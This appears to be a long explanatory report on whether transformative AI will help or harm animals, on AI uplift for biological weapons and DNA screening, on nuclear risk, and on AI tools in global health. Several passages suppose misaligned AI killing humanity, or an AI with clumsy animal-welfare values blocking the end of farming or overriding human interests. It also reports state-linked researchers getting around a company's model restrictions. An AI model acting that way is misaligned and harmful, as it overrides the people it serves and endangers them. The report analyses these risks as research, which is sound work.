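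Simon Eckerström Liedholm, a biologist at the research group Wild Animal Initiative, calls this indifference to animals "a feature rather than a bug" of current alignment work. Companies train language models on human writing and then reward the answers people like, so the models absorb ordinary attitudes toward animals. He cites a review of about 70 ethical guidelines and policy documents on AI, only two of which explicitly mentioned animal welfare. Anthropic has since added animal welfare to the list of values its model Claude should weigh.

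People's wishes are also inconsistent. Many say in surveys that they care about farm animals, then buy the cheapest chicken. An AI could go by what they buy, or try to work out what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer. AI researchers call such an idealised wish "coherent extrapolated volition". In *I used to think aligned ASI would be good for all sentient beings*, Dickens (2026) recalls once expecting researchers to align superintelligence in roughly this way, and feeling fairly confident that the result would recognise factory farming as wrong, but today's alignment methods are much cruder.

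Dickens puts a 30 percent chance on futures that leave enough time to find a deeper method, and a 15 percent chance on futures in which today's methods turn out to work. Most of the remaining probability goes to misaligned AI killing everyone. An AI aligned by a deeper method would have an 80 percent chance of being good for animals, and one aligned by today's methods 50 percent. Given that alignment succeeds, the overall chance is

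(0.30 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.50) / (0.30 + 0.15) = 0.70

Dickens describes all this as speculation, but the two parts of the sum are more useful than the total. If AGI arrives within a few years, companies will probably still be using something like today's methods, and Dickens gives those no better than even odds.

### How could bad treatment become permanent?

Attitudes to animals have changed before and could change again after AGI. Lock-in would prevent that by making it very hard to undo values, laws or physical arrangements that harm animals.

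Even if AI turns out well for people, the values of AI systems could prolong harm to animals. Suppose AI runs most companies and trains its own successors. If the first systems treat chicken farming as normal, later ones may do the same, and people who come to regret the practice may no longer be able to change the systems.

Laws and treaties could have a similar effect. Vaintrob and West compare the American rule on buying surplus farm products to contracts under which dockworkers still get paid for work that machines have taken over. Even rules written to protect nature could do harm. West's example is the Universal Declaration of the Rights of Mother Earth, which gives every being a right not to have its genes modified in ways that threaten its healthy functioning. If AI enforced that right forever, it might stop people from modifying farm animals to feel less pain.

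Old habits could also last without any law. Michael St Jules, commenting on Vaintrob and West's post, suspects that values change mainly because older generations die and younger ones grow up with different views. If AI greatly extended human life, people who grew up with McDonald's might still be eating there centuries later. St Jules isn't sure, though, that people attached to ordinary meat would want to live that long.

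The largest decisions may concern space. Settlers could take animals to other planets to build working ecosystems or because they like living among wildlife. Eckerström Liedholm points out that the number of animals on Earth can't fall below zero, but people could bring animals to a very large number of planets and could also create simulated animals that might be able to suffer.

### What did the March 2026 debate find?

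From 23 to 29 March 2026, users of the Effective Altruism Forum debated the statement "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals". They voted by placing an icon on a home page slider that ran from disagreement to agreement, and could add a comment. According to the organiser's round-up, *Best of*, people also wrote 18 posts for the debate.

In the discussion thread *AGI & Animals* (Tremlett, 2026), a user named Steven Rouk described the final chart as showing a small majority disagreeing. Votes clustered around "mostly disagree" and "slightly agree", with a large gap around "mostly agree". Few people were therefore confident that a good outcome for humans would be enough for animals, but many thought it might help.

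The vote is weak evidence about what will happen. The voters chose to take part, mostly belonged to one movement, and didn't have to know much about AI or animals. The wording also changed. In the announcement, *AGI & Animals Debate Week* (Tremlett, 2026), the statement included the word "probably", which meant a 70 percent likelihood, but the EA Forum's final version left it out. Dickens, whose estimate was exactly 70 percent, joked about having to vote in the exact middle. Some participants' answers show that the same position on the slider could mean quite different things.

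| Participant | Answer | What was behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Ronak Mehta | 100% agree | Superintelligence would have no reason to single out humans for good treatment |
| Aidan Kankyoku | 70% likely | A good outcome is likely, but too uncertain to stop working on animals |
| Simon Eckerström Liedholm | 30% likely | AI will probably adopt something close to present human values |
| Tristan Katz | 20% likely | Most animals are wild, and AI might fix current values in place |
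| Jim Buhler | 0% agree | Nobody has good grounds to believe the statement, or its opposite |

Eckerström Liedholm's 30 percent depends partly on his definitions. He counts a future as good for humans if they are at least as well off as they are today. His standard for animals is higher, because their good experiences must outweigh the bad ones, and by a clearly better ratio than now. If AI halved the suffering on farms but left most hens miserable, he would not count that future as good for animals.

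He started from even odds and lowered them because he mostly saw reasons for pessimism. If AGI arrives within about 5 to 25 years, attitudes toward animals have little time to improve first, and he thinks that if AGI goes well for humans, it will most likely be by adopting roughly the values of an average person today. He thinks animals could still do better if people remain free to change their values, or by accident, for example if cultivated meat turns out to be cheaper. He spent only a few days on the estimate and says he would change his mind if he saw evidence of greater public concern for animals, or of a strong tendency for that concern to keep growing after AGI.

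Buhler rejects attempts to quantify the answer. Many considerations could reverse it, Buhler argues, and any forecast is likely to miss some of them. Even someone who had found them all would have to weigh them by intuition, and no track record shows that such intuitions beat chance. Buhler therefore wants people to choose their priorities without assuming that AI safety either helps or harms animals.

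Buhler also questioned what a good future should be compared with. If misaligned AI killed everyone, factory farming would probably end, since nobody would be left to eat the meat. Someone who prevents that catastrophe keeps factory farming going for at least a while, so they can't count its later abolition as a pure gain for farm animals. This is a good objection to the claim that AI safety work automatically helps animals, but it doesn't address how animals would fare if people survived, which is what the voters were debating.

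Peter Wildeford, another participant, distinguished two readings of the statement. The first is that whatever makes AI safe for humans also makes it good for animals. Wildeford doubted this because an AI that imitates the values of 2025 won't automatically arrive at better ones. The second is that if humans do well, animals will tend to do well too, whatever the cause. Wildeford found this more plausible because a world in which humans do well would probably have fast growth and new technology, which might make factory farming uneconomic.

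### Would wealth or wisdom help animals?

Many voters pointed out that industrial technology made people richer and healthier but also made factory farming possible. Hannah McKay, who studies animal welfare at Rethink Priorities, said during a live discussion, *AGI & Animals Symposium* (Tremlett, 2026), that wealthy societies have expressed more concern for animals while also industrialising their farms.

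McKay listed several ways animals might benefit if AI turns out well for people. Secure and prosperous people might extend their moral concern to more beings. They might also have more money to spend on animals, invent better substitutes for meat, or build more rational institutions. An AI might reason its way to caring about animals and act accordingly. McKay was highly uncertain about all of these. For instance, new wealth could go to people with no interest in animals, and AI could improve factory farms as well as meat substitutes.

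Erich Grunewald answers the historical argument for the hopeful side. He thinks human values towards animals have improved, but so far too little to offset the effects of cheap industrial meat. He expects this to reverse because meat from animals has little room left to become tastier or more convenient, while substitutes have a lot, so acting on kind intentions should get easier. He compares this to the Industrial Revolution, which may have made many people worse off at first and better off later.

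Clatterbuck doubted that richer shoppers would pay for meat from well-treated animals, but a later forum post, *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete*, offers a more hopeful argument. It argues that farmers treat animals badly because treating them well costs money. If decent conditions for animals added $500 a year to a family's food bill, that would be 1 percent of a $50,000 income but only 0.01 percent of a $5 million income. At the higher income, the family might not notice the difference, and a law requiring better conditions would meet less resistance. But the post also notes that the food industry could already make many improvements at insignificant cost and doesn't.

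Other optimists expect better thinking to help animals. OscarD, who criticised GiveWell's discount rate, expects cheap intelligence to remove most practical trade-offs, so that the future depends on what people ultimately value. More people want animals to do well than want them to suffer. Camille, a commenter, can hardly imagine a process of careful reflection that ignores animals, but thinks it implausible that any company would build an AI around careful reflection.

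Elif Özdemir responded to this kind of hope by asking how humans look to other animals. We are far more intelligent than pigs, and we have used that intelligence mainly to get what we want from them. The comparison shows that intelligence alone doesn't protect animals, though a superintelligence might have different goals and treat them with more care.

Some of the disagreement comes from people imagining different futures. A commenter on *AI probably won’t make factory farms obsolete* observed that effective altruists outside animal welfare often seem almost certain that transformative AI will end factory farming, while animal advocates find the risk of its continuing unacceptably high. Another commenter, who works on AI safety, said this is because many people in that field expect biological humans to become a small minority, somewhat like the Amish today, among digital minds that don't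 eat. If that counts as things going well for people, most of the demand for meat disappears, but the demand may persist if billions of ordinary humans live on with far more money.

### Why wild animals may decide the answer

Ending factory farming would not change the lives of most animals, because wild animals far outnumber farmed ones. Many wild species produce far more young than can survive, and most of the young soon die of hunger, disease, injury or predation. Eckerström Liedholm is very uncertain whether wild animals experience more bad than good overall, though he thinks it somewhat more likely than not.

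Vaintrob and West expect people to keep animals mainly out of sentiment after the AI transition, so they tentatively suggest that most animal work aimed at that period should focus on animals in the wild. Kankyoku thought people who settled space would be more likely to take farms with them than nature. Katz replied that anyone able to reach other galaxies would surely know that meat is inefficient, whereas settlers would have practical reasons to bring ecosystems, such as maintaining an atmosphere.

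Buhler warned against settling the question by counting animals, because the answer depends on how many animals people could help and by how much. People control the lives of farmed hens, but even with advanced AI, people might improve the lives of only a tiny fraction of wild birds.

It is unclear whether AI could help wild animals. Today nobody knows how to stop predators from killing without wrecking the ecosystem. Alistair Stewart, of the Center for Reducing Suffering, imagined asking a powerful AI to find a way to stop hyenas from eating baby gazelles alive while preserving nature's beauty, but conceded that this might be naive. People would also have to want AI to intervene, and many believe that humans should leave nature alone. Lee Wall, another speaker at the symposium, worried that AI might lock in this belief.

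An animal welfare researcher who goes by Jo_ doubts that good intentions would matter much. He thinks changes in land use have affected the total welfare of animals far more than anyone's moral views. A future society that loved wildlife might therefore create vast numbers of animals with bad lives, while one that didn't care might use the land for something else and cause less suffering.

Jo_ also thought that AGI could be good for animals in most futures and still be bad for them on average. He guessed that a rogue AI would have at most about a 0.1 percent chance of spreading animals to other planets, and that a human-friendly AI would be at least ten times as likely to do so, which suggests a chance of about 1 percent for human-friendly AI. Suppose human-friendly AI has a 99 percent chance of removing one unit of suffering, and a 1 percent chance of leading people to fill other planets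 with wildlife, which adds 1,000 units. The expected change is 0.01 × 1,000 − 0.99 × 1, or about nine more units of suffering.

These numbers depend on uncertain assumptions. Tremlett replied that only the most capable systems could transform a planet, and that these may also be the hardest to align, so planets full of animals might be more common in futures with rogue AI. Jo_ accepted that this could undermine his guess and said he would not base any decisions on that guess. He also assumed that life in the wild is bad on balance. Someone who thinks it is good would count new wildlife as a benefit.

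### Do values trained into current models last?

The most direct way to influence these outcomes would be to make AI systems care about animals. Advocates can suggest changes to the documents that companies use to guide a model's behaviour, or create tests for companies to use in training. But today's models will soon be out of date, so any change needs to carry over to their successors.

Vaintrob and West see some reasons why guidelines about animals for current models might influence later ones. Companies may keep using similar documents and tests, and may copy old passages into new versions. Developers also train later models on some text that current models produce. A regulation or a company's long-term commitment would probably last longer than one sentence in one model's guidelines.

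But developers may invent training methods that don't use such documents. They may also drop a value that annoys customers, for example by making the AI lecture people who ask how to cook veal. Dickens doubts that a written list of values can keep a superintelligence aligned at all. If the list doesn't protect humans, a line in it about animals won't protect animals either.

Competition may also matter more than values. A farmer who cares about hens can still go bankrupt if a neighbour with crowded sheds sells eggs for less. Vaintrob and West suspect that AI systems could face the same pressure. If consideration for animals makes an AI slower or more expensive, companies may choose a different one.

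### How could animal-friendly values backfire?

An AI with strong but clumsy concern for animals could do harm. Vaintrob and West imagine an AI that keeps animal farming going when it would otherwise disappear for economic reasons, because the AI wants to act on specific beliefs about what is good for farm animals. Stewart asked whether they meant something like an AI that wants to reduce the suffering of farmed animals and prevents the end of farming so that it can keep pursuing that goal. Dickens thought that any superintelligence capable of misunderstanding its purpose so badly would almost certainly wipe out humanity anyway. West's concern about Mother Earth's rights is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on the AI misunderstanding its purpose. The AI would enforce exactly what people had written, even though they were wrong.

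Concern for animals could also endanger humans. Eckerström Liedholm warns of a "tyranny of the tiny", a phrase he takes from another writer. An AI that added up the welfare of every creature might give eight billion humans very little weight compared with tiny ocean crustaceans. He also thinks an AI with ideal values would probably be much harder to build than an obedient one, so advocates who insist on ideal values might raise the risk of catastrophe.

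For these reasons he prefers a general instruction to consider animals over a specific rule, such as never helping to plan a meal with meat. Vaintrob and West likewise prefer general values to detailed opinions about hens.

An obedient AI also poses a problem, because it would serve whoever controlled it. Stewart thinks people at Anthropic are much more sympathetic to animals than the public is, so animals might do better if that company gave its AI lasting values than if someone else built an AI that took orders. Tremlett leaned towards the AI that takes orders, because our current values are probably wrong in places and people need time to improve them, but admitted that this preference might change if only a few people gave the orders. So the safer choice for animals depends on how widely people share control of AI.

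### Is a small chance of success worth paying for?

Some advocates think their projects are worthwhile even though any one of them will probably fail. If future farms or planets with wildlife could hold vast numbers of animals, even a tiny increase in the chance of a good outcome might do more good than any reform today. A commenter on *AI probably won’t make factory farms obsolete* thought biological humans would probably not last into the far future, but still wanted effective altruists to treat ending factory farming as a top priority. The commenter saw a 15 percent chance that only biological beings can be conscious, in which case civilisations might spread through the galaxy in biological form and take their farms with them.

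Vaintrob and West reject this reasoning. As with cage-free pledges, they want a specific reason to expect a project to have a good effect after the transition. They think a project without such a reason is about as likely to do harm as good, and that higher stakes increase both the possible harm and the possible good.

Suppose the graduate could join a group that lobbies AI companies on behalf of animals, and that a trillion future animals are at stake. The numbers are invented. If her work had a 3 in a million chance of saving them and a 2 in a million chance of dooming them, the difference would be 1 in a million, so she could expect to save a million animals. If the chance of harm were 4 in a million, she could expect to doom a million. Raising the stakes to a thousand trillion would multiply both results by a thousand, but she still wouldn't know whether to expect to save animals or doom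 them.

The value of a small chance to influence the future therefore depends on knowing whether the influence would be good or bad. Anyone backing a project to make a 2026 model disapprove of cages would have to believe that the attitude will last through several generations of AI, affect decisions and still suit the animals that exist by then. A clause that lets people revise a treaty on settling space is easier to defend. It would be useful whether today's advocates are right or wrong about wild animals, because later generations could correct any mistake.

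Vaintrob and West think preventing bad lock-ins deserves more research than the other long-term ideas they considered. Despite their criticism of work on AI values, they think it would probably be good for future systems to care more about animals, and that people who are already well placed to bring this about could reasonably try. They would not move money or staff from promising projects to do it.

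## Does AI make pandemic prevention less needed or more urgent?

People who work on malaria or factory farming worry that AI will make their work unnecessary. AI may instead make biosecurity more urgent, because it could help someone start the kind of dangerous outbreak that biosecurity tries to prevent and contain.

Deliberately causing an epidemic takes knowledge, laboratory skill and materials. If AI supplies the first two, controls on materials become more valuable. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 people want to start an epidemic, one of them knows how, and controls on materials stop 90 percent of attempts. The controls then prevent 0.9 attempts on average. If AI raises the number who know how to 20, the same controls prevent 18 attempts, which makes them 20 times as valuable, but the number of attempts that get through also rises from 0.1 to 2. This conclusion holds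 only if AI supplies what would-be attackers lack.

### How much does AI help?

AI companies were testing their models for this danger by early 2024, and their warnings became more serious in 2025. Anthropic tightened its safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that its best models would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. In June, OpenAI warned that its upcoming models might give similar help to people with little or no training, Fortune (2025) reported.

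*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory test, which took place that summer in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with hardly any laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models, with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus.

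Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the internet group. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the internet group, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. AI users also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

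So few people finished that the trial's margin of error runs from AI cutting the chance of success by three quarters to AI more than doubling it. Forecasters had expected 12 percent to finish without AI and 27 percent with it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes them as a mix of superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists. Even well-informed people, then, overestimated both the novices and how much AI would help them. The trial also didn't test whether novices could get materials or set up a laboratory, and the AI models it used are now more than a year old.

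AI makes a much bigger difference on written and computer-based tasks. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 percent of expert virologists on questions about their own specialties, according to METR (2026). In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate on biology questions and computer tasks as novices without it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. AISI also says that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI's help, which is more worrying than Hong and colleagues' result.

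These results suggest that AI had removed much of the knowledge barrier by 2025, but a lack of practical skill still stopped most beginners. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a forum post, argues that novices are the wrong people to test. Trained biologists already have the practical skill, it argues, so AI would make some of them dangerous before it made novices dangerous. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, written by someone who helped run the trial, partly agrees. It recommends that researchers start piloting trials with experts now and repeat trials about every six months. It also says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world.

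Anthropic tests its models with experts and uses two thresholds. The first is whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and the second is whether it could replace the rare specialists needed to create new ones. Anthropic treats Claude Mythos 5.1 as if it has passed the first threshold and concludes that it has not passed the second. The experts found that the model was very good at reviewing research but produced few new ideas and tended to make mistakes that only a specialist would catch. Anthropic had reached the same conclusion about the second threshold for the model's predecessor, Mythos 5, but called it "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

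*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the model probably falls short of the second threshold. But it notes that the evidence may come from fewer than ten experts, and it finds it highly concerning that Anthropic did not ask anyone outside the company to check.

Some people seem to be trying to misuse these systems. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted five cases in which people used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*). It saw evidence that researchers linked to hostile states routinely get around its restrictions, but did not take the cases to mean that an attack was imminent. The same article reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70 percent of whom thought AI already meaningfully raises the risk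 of someone developing a biological weapon or will within two to three years. Many scientists still think present safeguards are enough, according to *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (MITテクノロジーレビュー, 2026).

### Screening orders for DNA

Companies can limit what their own models will answer, but they can't control models that anyone can download and modify. This makes physical safeguards more important, and the most developed one is screening DNA orders. Laboratories buy made-to-order DNA from specialist suppliers. Suppliers that screen orders check who the customer is and whether the DNA matches a sequence known to be dangerous.

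DNA screening in the United States used to be largely voluntary. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that requires scientists with federal life sciences funding to buy DNA only from certified suppliers. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that a government institute, NIST, will test the screening software, and that scientists who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. But the policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers, and a later president could change it. NTI wants Congress to extend screening to every supplier.

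The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI have also asked for a law requiring screening, in a June 2026 letter that leaders of American DNA companies signed too, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that an American law might lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening to keep their access to American customers.

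Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University calls screening only one of many tools. She wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help whether a pandemic was natural or deliberate. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomes the move to verified screening but doubts that NIST will get enough money to do its part, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026).

### Could AI make the defences good enough?

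AI might also help defenders so much that the world needs fewer people working on pandemics. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that AI's power to expand the range of solutions deserves at least as much attention as the threat. AI is already changing how health officials build disease monitoring systems, according to *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (Portside, 2026).

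One of Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 shows how AI could help defenders. Five biologists, each working with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the biologists were experts in plant disease. Their teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from experts, and the best plan from a non-expert team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who rated the task thought it would have been impossible without the model.

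Turning a plan into a product takes more invention for some defences than for others. Vaccines and drugs need a lot, but even for them the slow steps come after the design. Moderna designed its COVID vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome, so designing it faster would have saved a few days at most. AI could save more time by designing one vaccine that works against many viruses.

Masks and clean indoor air require little new technology. Good respirators already protect against airborne germs that nobody has identified yet, but someone has to manufacture and store them before an outbreak. An epidemic that doubles every five days grows about a thousandfold in 50 days, so a country that needs 50 days to increase mask production will have about a thousand times as many infections when it starts distributing masks as it would have had with a stockpile. Ventilation takes even longer because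 workers have to install it building by building.

Superintelligence with capable robots might do all this quickly, but AI could help attackers before it can build factories. Anyone with a computer can get advice as soon as a model can give it, while a stockpile takes years to fund and buy, so even people who expect AI to solve pandemics in 2035 have a reason to be stockpiling in 2027. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, therefore wants governments to build several layers of defence before anyone proves that AI-enabled weapons work.

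### Which biosecurity jobs keep their value?

The table compares five kinds of work in a world where AI progress stalls near its present level and one where it speeds up.

| Work | If AI progress stalls | If AI progress speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Testing what AI models can do in biology | Loses much of its value once people understand the existing models | Gains value, unless new models arrive faster than people can test them |
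| Screening DNA orders | Keeps its value, since present models already help on paper | Gains value until AI can reliably get around it |
| Early detection | Keeps its value against natural outbreaks | Gains value, though AI takes over much of the analysis |
| Protective equipment and clean air | Keeps its value | Gains value until factories can supply everyone within days |
| Policy | Keeps its value | Gains value if the rules take effect in time |

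**Model testing** depends most on AI of the five, and it also needs people now. The GovAI post says the main obstacle to more trials is a lack of talented staff, especially people who can run operations, rather than money. Tests can also go out of date quickly. Anthropic plans to drop one of its automated biology tests because it doubts that good scores correspond to anything that would work in a laboratory.

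Much of the work on **screening** is now technical and commercial. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) gives the funder Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030. More than 80 percent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, while honest scientists can still get DNA cheaply and easily. Reaching these goals will take software engineers and people who can persuade companies, as well as biologists.

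**Early detection** means finding an outbreak before hospitals fill up, for instance by checking sewage for unfamiliar genetic material. AI can search the results, but someone still has to collect the samples and get governments to share what they find. Work on **protective equipment** depends least on any forecast about AI, because a mask works the same way whether a virus came from a bat or a laboratory. This work therefore suits someone who is unsure about AI timelines.

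**Policy** work is slow. The White House issued its screening policy 15 months after the deadline in the president's order, and the policy will not take full effect until October 2027. Someone who expects dangerous AI in ten years has time to help write new laws, but someone who expects it within two should prefer to help carry out existing rules, such as this policy or the July 2026 policy on high-risk research. The July 2026 policy calls for monitoring the dangers of AI, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

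### Has money moved from pandemics to AI?

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum claimed, without giving figures, that funding for catastrophic risks other than AI had "fallen dramatically" while money for global poverty and animals had held steady. The researchers who replied said they were not experts on this funding, but suggested this could happen if a funder has one fixed budget for all catastrophic risks, because every extra dollar for AI would then come out of work on pandemics or nuclear war.

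The evidence on pandemic funding is mixed. Some AI money is going into biosecurity. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI companies, helped pay for Hong and colleagues' trial, together with Sentinel Bio. But a trial of chatbots doesn't add to a country's supply of masks, so total biosecurity spending could hold steady while the parts unrelated to AI shrink. The commenter's claim remains unproven without yearly totals that separate AI-related biosecurity spending from the rest. Pandemics do get little funding compared with other large risks. 80,000 Hours says climate change receives over ten times as much investment as engineered pandemics, although it considers the pandemics potentially more destructive.

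The MacArthur Foundation, long one of the biggest private funders of work on nuclear risk, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field. AI doesn't seem to have been the reason. The decision followed an evaluation that cast doubt on whether the foundation's main goal was achievable.

### Does the same shift apply to nuclear war?

AI is unlikely to change the bottleneck for nuclear weapons in the same way. The basic physics has been public for decades, and the main obstacle is getting enriched uranium or plutonium. Making either takes large, expensive plants that satellites and inspectors can often detect. Guarding these materials was already the most important safeguard, so AI that can explain the science increases the value of guarding them much less than it increases the value of DNA screening.

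Most of the danger of nuclear war comes from the nine countries that already have nuclear weapons. They have the knowledge and materials, so preventing a war depends on their leaders' judgement, fear of retaliation and time to check a warning. AI could weaken all three. It might give leaders bad advice, or help one country find another's hidden submarines, making the other country fear losing its ability to strike back. Faster weapons and analysis could also give leaders less time to discover that an alarm is false.

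AI may make some nuclear work more valuable, such as maintaining hotlines and keeping people in charge of launch decisions. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Turning that agreement into verifiable rules would take years of negotiation. The work would be worth doing even if AI progress stalled, since false alarms nearly led to disaster several times during the Cold War.

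## How are people in these fields adapting their work to AI, and does it help?

AI makes much biosecurity work more valuable even if the work itself doesn't change. People in global health and animal welfare have more often had to change what they do. Some now use AI in their existing work. Others have switched to working on obstacles that would remain even if AI solved the scientific problems. A smaller number try to influence AI systems, or the rules for them, on behalf of poor people or animals.

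| Change | A job in global health or poverty | A job in animal welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI as a tool | Nurse on a text message service for mothers | Trainer who shows campaigners how to use AI |
| Work on the remaining obstacle | Adviser to a medicines regulator in a poor country | Lawyer who fights bans on cultivated meat |
| Influence AI or its rules | Economist who studies how automation affects poor countries' trade | Researcher who tests how AI models treat animals |

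### AI tools in health care

Many health organisations advertise AI, but it is often hard to tell what it does for them. In late 2025 the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) commissioned a quick review of the field, Rethink Priorities' *AI for Health*, which covers 258 organisations. Just under half probably used frontier AI such as large language models. Another 94 promoted their AI but probably relied on older methods, and 23 did not advertise any AI. Of the 73 that most clearly used frontier AI, the researchers could confirm only 25 as active in low- or middle-income countries.

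*AI for Health*, by Emerson, Kudymowa and colleagues, also gives rough estimates of how much good some of these organisations do per dollar, which differ by a factor of more than 1,000. Tools that detect outbreaks or diagnose diseases looked promising, especially in poor countries, while apps that encourage healthier habits looked weak. Most of the benefit came from reaching more patients rather than from diagnosing each one more accurately. But the paper points out that saving clinicians' time increases access to care only where their time is the bottleneck.

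The newest tools usually have the least evidence behind them, according to Rethink Priorities. But researchers have carefully tested a few well-known projects, and the results are more modest than the publicity suggested.

### A message service for mothers

Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan nonprofit, began by texting appointment reminders to pregnant women, who started writing back with questions. Its service, PROMPTS, now receives 15,000 questions a day, according to NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026). AI identifies each message's topic and urgency. About 7 percent look urgent and go straight to one of 18 nurses, who can phone the woman. That is fewer than 60 a day for each nurse, compared with more than 800 if the nurses had to answer every question.

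*Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* (Vatsa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested the service with 6,139 pregnant women at 40 health facilities, some of which were randomly chosen to invite women to join. In phone surveys, women from those facilities scored higher than the others on five of six measures, including knowledge, preparation for birth and care of the newborn. The gains were between 0.06 and 0.09 standard deviations. A gain of 0.08 would move a woman in the middle of a group of 100 up about three places. For example, women from the inviting facilities could name 2.0 signs of labour, compared with 1.8 for the others, and 22 percent reached the hospital less than two hours before giving birth, compared with 25 percent.

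The trial found no significant effect on whether women sought care for danger signs such as bleeding, and getting them to do so is probably the main way the service could save lives. The trial was also too small to detect a change in deaths. Because it compared the whole service with no service, it can't show how much the AI added to ordinary reminders.

People who read only summaries will get a different impression of PROMPTS. Nash (2026), in *AI & The Future of Development*, reports that mothers using the service were 3.5 times more likely to seek care for danger signs, and that it contributed to a 27 percent fall in newborn deaths at partner facilities. Nash doesn't say what kind of study produced these figures, and the first is hard to reconcile with the randomised trial. Still, small gains can add up when a service is cheap and reaches many people. Williams (2026), in *How one SMS service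 keeps AI working for 4.4 million mothers*, reports Jacaranda's figure of 4.4 million mothers reached in four countries by November 2026.

### A second opinion for clinicians

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of training see patients on their own. Its tool, AI Consult, reads their notes and warns them of possible mistakes. One officer told Michigan Public (2026) that it had helped her catch a baby's heart defect she would otherwise have missed.

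In an early study of 39,849 visits, clinicians with an AI decision support tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors, according to OpenAI, which supplied the model and took part in the research. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial that tested whether patients did better. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0 percent of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the margin of error ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The trial therefore doesn't show that patients benefited, but it doesn't rule out a useful effect.

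Experts reviewed 1,000 of the AI's most serious warnings and rated 92 percent of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Yet clinicians fully followed the advice in only about 20 percent of these cases and ignored it in 23 percent. The experts thought most of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified. A more capable model might give better advice, but someone would still have to get clinicians to use it.

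The AI cost 4 cents per patient, or $40 per 1,000 patients. The researchers' central estimate, which could be wrong, was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. If it is right, preventing each failure cost $8, not counting software and training. A clinic could therefore reasonably keep using the tool while researchers look for firmer evidence, especially since the trial found no sign that it caused harm.

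### Finding the poorest people in Togo

In 2020 the government of Togo wanted to send emergency cash to poor people during the pandemic, but it had no register of who was poor. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers helped the government choose recipients. They used satellite images to find the poorest districts. They then surveyed a sample of phone users about their living standards, matched the answers to phone records, and trained software to predict people's poverty from their phone use.

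The programme could afford to pay 29 percent of people in the 100 poorest districts. The table shows how many of the poorest 29 percent each method would have reached.

| Method of choosing | Reached out of every 100 who should have qualified |
|---|---|
| At random | 30 |
| Everyone in the poorest small districts | 33 |
| Everyone in the poorest large districts | 39 |
| The poorest occupations | 41 |
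| Phone records and machine learning | 47 |

For the same money, the phone method would reach about a fifth more of the intended people than paying everyone in the poorest large districts would. But it would still miss 53 out of every 100, and people without a phone could not be paid. Nash reports that the method cut the exclusion of eligible people by 8 to 14 percent. This figure matches the gap of 8 to 14 people per 100 between the phone method and the two district-based methods, but it doesn't show how many people the programme still missed.

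A good household register would have worked better, reaching 63 of every 100 people in a simulated national programme, compared with 50 for the phone method. But Togo didn't have one and couldn't have built one during the pandemic. The study therefore supports using phone data in an emergency more than it supports giving up on registers. It also measured only who would get the money, and better targeting doesn't increase the budget.

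### Working on the obstacle that would remain

In 2026 Coefficient Giving invited proposals for work that prepares for transformative AI, including the approval and distribution of medicines that AI helps discover. Mousa, a programme officer there, explains that clinical trial sites and regulators in poor countries take a long time to build, so work on them has to start before the new medicines arrive. The funder also wants to support new organisations and people who haven't worked on AI before.

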